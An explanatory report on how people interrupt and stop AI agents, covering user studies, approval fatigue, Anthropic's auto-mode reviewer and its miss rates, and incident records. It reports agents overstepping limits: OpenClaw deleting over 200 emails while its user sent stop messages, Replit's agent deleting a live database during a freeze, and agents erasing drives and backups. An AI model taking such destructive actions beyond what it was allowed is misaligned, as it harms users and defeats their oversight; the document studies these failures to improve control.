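The switch, "Block AI enhancements", turns off five kinds of feature: translation of web pages, descriptions of images in PDF files, suggestions for grouping tabs, summaries in link previews, and a sidebar for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It also blocks AI features that Mozilla adds later, along with the pop-ups that advertise them. The choice survives updates, so users don't have to check for new AI features after each one. They can instead control the features one by one.

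The Firefox switch covers the browser's own AI features, not AI on the websites people visit. A search engine can still put an AI summary above its results, and an online shop can still show a chatbot. Someone who expects "Block AI enhancements" to remove AI from websites too could see such a summary and think the switch is broken. Firefox could prevent this by explaining the limit in a sentence beside the switch.

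The grouping also mixes features with very different risks. Firefox translates pages on the user's own computer, but a chatbot in the sidebar sends what the user types to another company. Someone who uses the control to stop the chatbot also loses translation. That seems a reasonable trade-off for being able to turn everything off in one click, since the user can turn any single feature back on.

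Mozilla's announcement gave no target for how many people should use the switch, and there appears to be no published count of how many have. Mozilla's own figures could miss many of the people who most wanted the switch, because people who dislike AI features may be more likely than others to stop Firefox from sending usage data to the company.

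## What user studies and usage records show about interrupting AI agents

Mozilla's usage data may miss many people who use its AI switch, but a company whose servers run an AI agent's model can count almost every interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives such counts for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer programs. The counts don't show what people noticed before they interrupted, or why others let the agent continue, but user studies can help answer those questions.

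### What first-time users find confusing

For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), Shome, Krishnan and Das asked 31 people to think aloud while using two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, for simple tasks of the kind that companies advertise. The agents mostly succeeded and people were generally impressed, but the researchers identified five usability problems.

Several of these problems make it harder for users to step in. Users misunderstood what the agents could do, which makes it hard to tell an odd but sensible step from a mistake. The agents also produced an overwhelming amount of communication. A parent who wants to know whether her shopping agent has gone wrong might have to search through dozens of messages about pages it has opened and buttons it has clicked.

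The agents didn't adapt to different ways of working together, were poor at recognising their own limits, and acted as though they already had the user's trust. Because the researchers chose tasks that the agents could do, participants probably had little need to stop them. The study is therefore better evidence of why people lose track of an agent than of whether they can stop one.

### What people do while an agent works

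Many agent tasks take a few minutes. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company about these waits. Eleven of them used agents several times a day.

Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One saw it looking in the wrong folder and stopped the run. Incident collections would be unlikely to include a success like this. But most participants found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow. One kept missing when a run finished, even while watching for it. Another couldn't judge what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it."

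Most participants also looked away at times. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. They couldn't plan their time because, as one said, a task might take five seconds or an hour. In the wedding photos example, the same person could be the owner at the screen one minute and the owner in the other room the next.

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat next to the agent's own, which points out decisions the agent has made without asking. With Sidecar, the 16 participants in a test spent less time away from the task and felt more involved in what the agent was doing. Some noticed that their own instructions had left important choices open. But participants reported a heavier mental workload, partly because they had to work out how Sidecar's suggestions related to the main conversation.

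Sidecar can't act on the agent's work, and the test didn't measure whether people stopped mistakes sooner. Getting people to watch the screen may not be enough anyway. Feng and colleagues warn that people can become complacent or distracted even when an agent requires them to watch it on sensitive websites.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people can miss errors even when they read an agent's account of its work. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent that controls a web browser. They ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan or take over the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended in a wrong answer.

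One participant ordered garlic puffs and fries with a pizza. The participant believed the agent's report that it had added three items to the basket, but the basket contained only two. The picture of the browser beside the report was accurate.

The researchers later designed a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display. A clearer display can therefore help some users notice problems sooner while making others less likely to look for them.

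### Experiments that plant an error

Few experiments have tested whether people catch an error planted in an agent's work. Most of those tested people either when the agent asked for approval before acting or after it had finished.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew some Python six tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but had a hidden defect. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

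Participants readily identified the visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. This supports the prediction that people respond better to faults they can perceive than to software that fails silently.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. With only 11 cases in the second group, the true drop could be much smaller. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

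Participants who dealt with a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes. These times include instructing the agent and repairing the code, so they aren't reaction times. Still, someone who needs several minutes of careful reading to find a mistake can't stop an agent in time if it will do damage within 40 seconds.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to a test of stopping an agent. In the study, 22 people watched recordings of Operator on websites designed to manipulate customers, for example by ticking a box in advance. They could pause the recording, or skip the rest of the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. They also did similar tasks alone. They avoided 10 of the 16 manipulative designs more often when supervising Operator than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. The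 share who avoided being manipulated by boxes ticked in advance was 33% when working alone and 80% when supervising.

Much of this improvement came from caution. People often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, even if they hadn't spotted the trap. Stopping this early is sensible when little is at stake, and people lost nothing by skipping a recording. Someone halfway through booking a holiday would have more reason to let the agent finish.

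People supervising the agent also reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone, because they looked mainly at whatever the agent had selected. Eight of the 22 said they switched between the agent's written plan and the browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed too fast.

The best evidence on people without technical training comes from Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

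People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of this overreach. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI reviewer had passed to them, including all seven that went too far, and blocked 54%. A third group first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40%.

The rules did little because 81% of them were "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. People who had made rules then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Making rules may have reassured them. Recruitment for their group also continued after the others had closed, so the groups may have differed slightly. People in all three groups felt they had a lot of control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much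 overreach they let through.

Some approvals may have been reasonable. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to call, but many travellers would welcome it. Of those asked to approve each action, only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

None of these experiments timed a person who had to notice trouble in a live run and stop it before losing something.

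### Agents that pause by themselves

If people often fail to notice when they should step in, the agent could stop and ask them. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent, built for blind and low-vision people, who can't supervise an agent by watching its browser.

In one study, researchers had four blind or low-vision people use an ordinary agent for a week and collected 638 requests. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours cost the same, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others. She had no reason to interrupt because she didn't know there was a choice. Of the tasks the agent could do, 13% had several equally good options and 19% lacked details it needed.

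At each step, Morae checks the user's request against the current page and its own earlier actions to find choices the user hasn't specified. If it finds an important one, it pauses and presents the options in a form that works with screen readers, which read the screen aloud. It also announces each action as it happens. In a study of 10 blind and low-vision people, participants completed more tasks with Morae than with Operator or an agent that never paused. Their choices also matched their preferences better, and they felt more in control.

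An agent that paused at every choice would soon become tiresome. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* were happy to let an agent fill in forms and search through settings, but they wanted to make purchases and other important decisions themselves. One didn't want an agent to shop for her at all, "Because it's my money." These preferences suggest that how an agent pauses should depend on what is at stake. It could announce a routine step without stopping, ask a short question about a minor choice such as a flavour, and wait for explicit consent before a payment. Herrmann similarly argues for interventions of different sizes, though here the agent starts them.

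Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 12% it needed a password or other access, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting.

When an agent pauses on its own, the user doesn't have to take the first step of a stop, which is noticing a problem. But the agent does this only when it detects that it is unsure. An agent that confidently misreads "clean up my photos" as "delete my photos" won't pause to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

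### Approval fatigue and automatic review

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of the prompts, or 97% in a later count.

If 97 out of 100 commands are safe, an attentive reviewer will approve 97, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are tired or careless. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention or approving out of habit, researchers have to include a command that everyone should refuse.

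Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which an outside company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect who reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly probably get through more of them. But these two factors probably don't fully explain such a low refusal rate.

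People in Yan's experiment had no technical background but did much better. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing in plain language what the assistant wanted to do, with the amount or recipient where relevant, whereas a coding agent's prompt usually shows a command. Fewer prompts, clearer wording and the kinds of action involved could all have helped, but neither experiment varied them separately.

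*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports the idea that the wording of approval prompts matters. It examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do. A prompt to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain anything. In 80 of the reports, including some of those 31, users had switched approvals off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time.

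Anthropic's remedy is auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. The agent can read files and edit those within the project without review. For other actions, the reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and reasons at greater length only if something looks wrong. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve a bad action. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

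In the test with the dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of them. People refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Auto mode did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic says that people who already check every action carefully may lose some protection by switching to auto mode.

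The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists attacks hidden in web pages and files.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code subscription plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps. Users will see far fewer prompts, so they may give each one more attention. But a user who is prompted only after 20 blocked actions has to make sense of a session she hasn't been following.

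### Why experienced users interrupt more

Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic measured how often users interrupted Claude. New users, with about 10 sessions, interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Across a similar range of experience, the share of sessions that users let run without any manual approval rose from about 20% to over 40%.

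A person with a 5% chance of interrupting each turn has a 64% chance of interrupting at least once in a 20-turn session. If the chance per turn is 9%, that rises to 85%. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so many ended before anyone had much time to step in.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes these interventions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring Claude.

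The change in settings could account for the whole increase. Suppose that people interrupt 21% of turns when approvals are off and 1% when they are on, however experienced they are. If 20% of turns run without approvals, the overall interruption rate is 5%, and if 40% do, it is 9%. In that case, people would have swapped one kind of control for another, as Anthropic says, without getting better at spotting trouble.

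The increase could also occur because people who interrupt less are more likely to stop using Claude Code. If 80 of 100 new users interrupt 4% of turns and the other 20 interrupt 9%, the average is 5%. If the 80 then leave, the average among experienced users will be 9%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Following the same people from their first session would show how much of the increase this explains. Anthropic raises another possibility, that experienced users attempt harder tasks that need more guidance.

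Experienced users may oversee an agent mainly before and after it works. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) seldom watched the agent in real time. They revised its plan before it started, set it up to avoid known mistakes and reviewed the work afterwards. A user who works this way might interrupt the agent only after happening to look at the screen.

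Most interruptions also seem meant to guide the agent rather than stop it for good. According to Anthropic, people interrupted Claude to correct it or give it missing technical information in 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves in 14%. An AI model classified these reasons, and none of the common ones was specifically about preventing damage. If experienced users, who interrupt in 9% of turns, do so for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude or give it missing information in only about 3% of turns.

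Researchers don't all mean the same thing by "interruption". *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests whether agents can handle a new instruction in the middle of a task and then continue. An agent could do very well on that test and still be hard to switch off. A count of interruptions also doesn't show whether the agent complied, and Wang and colleagues found incidents in which agents carried on after users objected.

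Claude Code's users are also mostly programmers, who can run a program to see if it works and often have tools that restore an earlier version. A parent can't send an email to test it and then take it back. The 5% and 9% interruption rates are therefore weak evidence of how often she would interrupt an agent that handles her correspondence.

### What a low interruption rate can mean

Suppose two agents are each run 1,000 times, and users interrupt 50 runs of each. With the first agent, 60 runs go wrong and users stop 45 of them. With the second, 300 go wrong and users again stop 45. The interruption rate is 5% for both, but the first agent's users stop 75% of the bad runs and the second agent's users stop only 15%.

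The second agent's users might not know that they can interrupt it. They might know but worry about losing an hour of finished work, which increases the loss from stopping in the wager model. Or they might not have noticed anything wrong, like the programmers who were confident in defective code. A company that sees only the 5% figure might conclude that the users are satisfied.

A product team could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time for a randomly chosen half of its users.

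| Why people rarely interrupt | A more visible stop button | A promise to keep finished work | What users do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are satisfied | Little change | Little change | Keep the results |
| They don't know the control | More interruptions | Little change | Undo work, or close the app to stop the agent |
| They fear losing work | Little change | More interruptions | Let bad runs finish, then repair them |
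| They don't notice mistakes | Little change | Little change | Find errors days later, if at all |

If users are told that stopping an agent keeps its finished work, that has to be true. The team also has to check which runs people interrupt more often after a bright new stop button is added, because the button may only lead them to stop agents that are doing well.

To reliably detect a rise from 5% to 6%, these experiments would need about 8,000 turns in each group, and more if a few people contribute most of the turns. That is a small number for a company with millions of users.

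The team can't tell from the first two tests whether users were satisfied or failed to notice mistakes, so it also has to find out how many runs went wrong. It could review a random sample of runs, with users' permission, or plant harmless errors in the work of volunteers.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often people step in, how far into the task they do so, how much of the work they then do and whether they hand control back. Someone who steps in early, makes one click and hands the task back is probably steering the agent, while someone who takes over near the end and never hands it back may have given up on it.

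A new default can change interruption figures overnight, so comparisons over time need care. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The difference comes from the software pausing less often and doesn't measure user satisfaction.

### When the stop button depends on the developer

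Users may rarely interrupt an agent simply because the product has no working stop button. Staufer and colleagues found a documented stop control for only 20 of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, though some of the others may have an undocumented one.

The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. An undocumented control, though, may be of little use to a user who turns to the help page during an emergency.

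Having few chances to intervene matters especially with browser agents, because they can fill in forms and buy things while logged in as the user, and stopping them late can cost the user money.

Even where a platform offers a stop button, each developer may have to connect it. Slack, a workplace chat service, lets other companies build agents that people use inside its conversations. According to Slack's developer page *agent_session_stopped event*, an app must subscribe to the notice Slack sends when somebody clicks stop. If the app hasn't subscribed, users see a loading symbol they can't click. A person can therefore find that only one of two similar-looking agents in the same Slack workspace can be stopped.

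Subscribing only makes the button appear. When a user clicks it, Slack stops any message the app is still writing into the conversation, but the app itself has to end the work behind the message, confirm this to the user and change the status from "processing". If a developer handles only the status change, the user sees the text stop and the status change but can't tell from the screen that the agent is still working.

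## What incident records show about failed attempts to stop AI

A usage log records an attempt to stop an AI only if the software recognized it. If someone shouts at a speaker or types the wrong word to an agent and it keeps running, the log looks as if nobody tried to stop it. Incident collections can include these failed attempts because they start from reported harm. Two large studies of such collections appeared in 2026.

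### Sorting 695 incidents by what went wrong

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, drew on two public catalogues that summarise news reports of AI failures, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the reports behind each and dropped 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no breakdown between an agent and a person.

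The researchers grouped similar incidents into 12 kinds of failure, which they revised over more than sixteen rounds. An incident can belong to more than one kind. They also split the incidents by autonomy. At low autonomy, a person takes part in every step, as in an ordinary chat. At high autonomy, the agent takes the lead and the person delegates, approves or watches. Two researchers coded a fifth of the incidents separately and agreed well, especially on autonomy.

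Five of the 12 kinds bear most directly on stopping.

| What failed | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it spread | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Insufficient control: no easy way to pause, redirect or limit the system | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention: the failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff: somebody tried to regain control and couldn't | 42 | 25 | 17 |
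| No effective repair: nobody could undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Whole collection | 695 | 453 | 242 |

The failed interventions come closest to a broken kill switch, but most of them involved conversation. For example, users of the companion app Replika told the chatbot to stop its sexual advances, and it continued. This was a serious failure, but the users could still close the app. Only 17 of the 42 failed interventions involved an agent that kept acting by itself. In one, an Australian telecommunications company's software kept mistakenly sending technicians to jobs while staff tried to stop it. Even if they had succeeded, they would still have had to deal with the technicians already on the road.

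Almost all the incidents in which people missed the chance to intervene involved highly autonomous systems. This is partly a matter of definition, because someone who takes part in every step usually gets a chance to object before the next one. The six exceptions include an Apple feature that summarises news alerts, which announced the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place. The phone delivered the summary as soon as the software had written it, so nobody had time to stop it.

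### Who stopped the system, if anyone did

Perez used only the AI Incident Database and examined what, if anything, had stopped each system. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents using instructions he fixed in advance. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

Perez found that nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, about 80%. He does not count a stop that comes after the harm is over. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop.

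Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system halted it in real time in only 32. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began posting racist messages, and the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. No user or passenger could have done either, so the share of incidents with a stop, 20%, is weak evidence of how often an ordinary person succeeds.

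The same caution applies to the incidents without a stop. In 340 of them, somebody had a stop available and did not use it, but "somebody" can mean an authority that never invoked its legal power or a person standing beside a switch. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, and Perez classified what was missing.

| Type of harm | Authority to stop the system was missing | Technology was missing | Share missing authority |
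|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of missing authority. It would have been technically simple to switch off, but neither the courts that heard challenges to it nor anyone else did so. The robot at the mall lacked the necessary technology, because it could not recognise the danger in time.

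Part of this pattern comes from a coding rule. Perez classified deepfakes and other AI-made content on online platforms as cases of missing authority, though he also recorded that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave that difficulty more weight would move many cases into the technology column.

The row for physical harm also contains fewer machines than one might expect. Of the 51 cases with missing technology, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice, 15 involved vehicles and nine involved robots. Technology was also missing in 30 of the 35 cases in which an autonomous system had no stop, but only six of those 30 involved software agents, so they provide very little evidence about an agent on somebody's laptop.

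The two models agreed in 80% of incidents about what had stopped the system, but in only 60% about whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had set beforehand. All but the rule on AI-made content favoured the answer less helpful to his argument. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the models agreed, and corrected five. The finding that most reported harms ran their course is therefore much more reliable than the split between cases where people ignored an available stop and cases where none existed.

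Perez found a stop in 32% of incidents with autonomous systems and 18% of those with the least autonomous ones, whereas Wang and colleagues found that users of highly autonomous agents often had no time to step in. Both findings can be right because Perez can count stops made by people other than the user. For example, after a driverless car hits someone, a regulator may suspend the whole fleet, but the passenger may have had no time to do anything.

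### Why the counts are not failure rates

Readers can't calculate a failure rate from either collection because neither includes a denominator, such as the number of times people tried to stop an agent. The 42 failed interventions could have come from 400 attempts or 40 million.

The 80% figure for incidents without a stop looks more like a rate because both the stopped and the unstopped systems come from the same database. But they may not have had the same chance of getting into it. The relation is

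recorded odds of a stop = true odds × (chance of reporting a stopped case ÷ chance of reporting an unstopped case).

The database records 241 stopped cases and 972 others, so about 20% were stopped. That would also be the true share if journalists and database editors picked up stopped cases as often as the others. If they picked up stopped cases a tenth as often, the true share would be 71%, and if a hundredth as often, 96%. As with escalators, a stop that works in time is less likely to be reported. The database accepts near misses but labels them inconsistently, so nobody can use them to estimate the difference in reporting.

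Coverage is patchy even among reported incidents. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in their collection. At that rate, their two sources held about 230 more, and the 695 incidents they had collected were roughly three quarters of the total. They also compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one catalogue and 16 in the other, with only six in both. If the catalogues had drawn independently from one pool of news stories, that pool would contain about 53 such incidents (20 × 16 ÷ 6), of which the catalogues hold 30. But both sets of editors are likely to include the most famous cases, which would make 53 too low.

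Both studies also use the AI Incident Database, so a gap in that database affects both. Many of the incidents with highly autonomous agents are recent, so any comparison with less autonomous agents is partly a comparison of new products with old ones.

Wang and colleagues add that neither catalogue records how many actions the agent had taken since a person last gave it input, or whether the person could undo the result. Anyone investigating why a particular stop failed usually needs other evidence.

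### Four messages to an agent deleting email

Such evidence exists for one case. Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, had used an OpenClaw agent on a small test inbox without trouble. She then pointed it at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting mail without waiting for her instruction. Willison (2026) published her account on 23 February with a description of her screenshot, which shows the time of each message but not the date.

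Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue sent four messages from her phone, but the agent kept running commands. A comment attached to one command read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue finally ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended the process there. By then, according to Wang and colleagues, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

At that time OpenClaw recognised six stop words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The code, shown in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, ignored capitalisation and surrounding spaces, then compared the whole message with the list. A separate rule recognised "/stop". A release two days after Willison's post added new phrases, and the old and new lists show how each version would treat each of her messages.

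| Time | Yue's message | Six-word list | List after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No match | No match |
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" | No match | Stops the run |
| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | No match, because "stop" is only part of it | Stops the run |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No match, for the same reason | Stops the run |

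None of the four messages matched the old list. The single word "stop" would have ended the run under the list's rules, but Yue's last two messages failed because she added more text to it.

OpenClaw (2026) dated the release 25 February, 02:59 UTC, and listed the work as change 25103 in the release notes of its official GitHub repository, openclaw/openclaw. According to the notes, the change added "stop action", "stop run", "stop agent", "stop openclaw", "please stop" and related phrases, along with stop words in nine other languages. It also made the program ignore punctuation at the end of a message. An early version included a test to ensure that "do not do that" would not stop the agent, but the release made the phrase a stop command.

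Another setting determined what happened to a message that didn't match. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), which reproduces OpenClaw documentation from January, gives the default as "collect", which held messages that arrived during a run until it ended and then delivered them to the agent together. The present default, which lets such messages steer the running task, came only with a release on 29 April, according to realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026).

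If Yue was using the default setting, the language model directing the deletions would not have received any of her four messages while it was working. This is an inference, since she hasn't published her settings or explained why the messages failed. Her explanation covers only why the agent started deleting. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its memory of the conversation, and in doing so it lost her instruction not to act.

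The inference is fairly strong because two of the new phrases in the code are identical to her third and fourth messages apart from capital letters, and they were added within days. OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) reported both the lost inbox and the new stop phrases on 25 February but did not connect them.

The wording of an incident record can hide the possibility that a stop command never reached the model. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes an agent that "ignored her commands". A developer who read only that might try to train a more obedient model, but if the model never received the commands, the developer should change the program that sorts the messages.

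Yue is an expert on AI, but she didn't know the exact phrase OpenClaw required to stop. OpenClaw's fix resembles Toyota's decision to let drivers shut off the engine with three quick presses of the engine button.

The remedy is narrow, however. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list. The February code wouldn't have matched "Stop, don't do anything" either, because it ignored punctuation only at the end of a message, and the comma in the middle would have prevented a match. The present list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, adds "halt" but no longer includes "wait", perhaps because people often write "wait" without meaning to end a task.

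The list is strict because a program that ended the run whenever a message contained the word "stop" would cause many false activations. "Don't stop until you've finished" and "ask the plumber to stop by on Friday" would both trigger it. A pause would be a better response to such messages. Suppose a needless pause wastes one minute, while missing a real order to stop leads to five hours of recovering email. By the wager formula, pausing is worthwhile if more than one in 301 of these messages is a real order to stop.

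Since April, a message such as "stop deleting my emails" has been more likely to reach the model during the run, but it may still arrive too late. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that an ordinary message doesn't interrupt an action in progress. If the agent has started several actions together, all of them finish before the model receives the message. Unlike an ordinary request to stop, a recognised stop command takes a separate route and reports whether the run stopped. Users can also choose the "interrupt" setting, which makes any new message end the current run.

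Even the right command can fail because of a software fault. The June issue of OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) lists a fix for a fault that made "/stop" do nothing while the agent was condensing its memory at the user's request. Yue's agent condensed its memory automatically, so that fault probably doesn't explain her case.

### Nine seconds, a locked flat and a typed freeze

Yue had time to send four messages and run to another device, but nobody had time to send even one when a coding agent in the program Cursor deleted the database of a company called PocketOS. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment. It used a digital key that the company had obtained for managing web domains, but the key also allowed it to delete live data. The agent deleted the database and its backups in about nine seconds.

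Anyone trying to stop the deletion therefore had nine seconds at most. In the wedding photo case, the owner was watching the screen and still needed 18 seconds. She would have needed ten even if she had decided instantly. Someone would also have had the full nine seconds only if they were watching from the start, which is unlikely during a routine task. No stop button could reliably have saved the database. A key that worked only for web domains would have saved it, and a day's delay before deletion would have given the company time to react.

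In Germany, an Amazon Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while its owner was out. There was plenty of time to stop it, but no usable control. The owner couldn't stop it from his phone, and the neighbours couldn't get past his locked door, so they called the police, who went in and unplugged it. A large red button on the speaker wouldn't have helped, because nobody was in the room to press it. The owner needed a working way to stop the speaker remotely, or a speaker that turned itself down at night.

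In the Replit case, the user had no reason to stop the agent because he thought he already had. In July 2025, a company founder using Replit's coding agent told it not to make any changes, an instruction programmers call a freeze. The agent still ran destructive commands and deleted the company's live database, which he found out afterwards. It then reported that it had acted "during an active code and action freeze". Of the six steps, his attempt failed at confirmation, because the freeze was only a sentence in a chat and he had no switch or light to check whether it was in force.

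### Limits before the run and undo afterwards

Wang and colleagues argue that people need to be able to limit what an agent can do before it acts, stop it while it acts, and reverse the result afterwards. In the incidents they studied, users could easily hand over authority but had few ways to limit it. Where a limit existed, it often applied to the whole product. For example, the design company Figma switched off a tool for everyone after the tool kept producing copies of Apple's weather app. People who regained control often did so from outside the conversation, by using another device or pulling a plug.

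The Replit case supports the point that a prohibition typed into a chat is only a request, like any other message to the model. In Yue's case, the prohibition disappeared from the model's memory. A limit on the agent's permissions doesn't depend on the model's memory or judgement. If the Replit agent had had read-only access to the live database, the founder's freeze would have been enforced.

Limiting permissions also prevents smaller mistakes. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking him. If he had been able to let it search but not pay, it would have given him a list of prices, which was all he wanted. Wang and colleagues have in mind this kind of control, which falls between full delegation and shutdown.

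Approval rules may not stop an AI agent if a company gives it too much access. At Amazon, two people normally had to approve a change to a live system, but an agent sent to fix a bug inherited an engineer's elevated access and did not need the second approval. It deleted and rebuilt part of a cloud service, which was then offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The agent should have had its own, narrower access.

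Such controls were missing in incidents that went badly, but incident records can't show how much they would help in general, because users whom a spending limit protected have nothing to report. The OpenClaw incident also complicates the argument for these controls, since Yue already had a phrase that would end one task without disabling the agent. She needed that command to recognize the words she used. With more controls, users would have more phrases and settings to learn, and few would learn them before they needed them.

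Undo is useful because it works even if the user notices the mistake late, but someone has to build it before the agent acts. Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but instead erased an entire drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. The owner recovered little, and an undo button added the next day could not have restored the rest. PocketOS had the same problem because the agent deleted its backups along with its database.

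A designer could let an email agent move messages to the trash but never empty it. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages for 30 days, so a person who checked the trash once a week would have several chances to catch a mistake. It is unclear why the 30-day period didn't protect Yue. A comment in one of her agent's commands described moving mail to the trash, but Wang and colleagues report that the deletions were irreversible. The agent may also have deleted messages permanently, or some reports may have overstated the loss.

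Keeping deleted material can harm people who want it gone. A woman who asks an agent to erase messages before her partner sees them may be in danger if they stay in the bin for a month. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent move things to the bin but leave permanent deletion to her.

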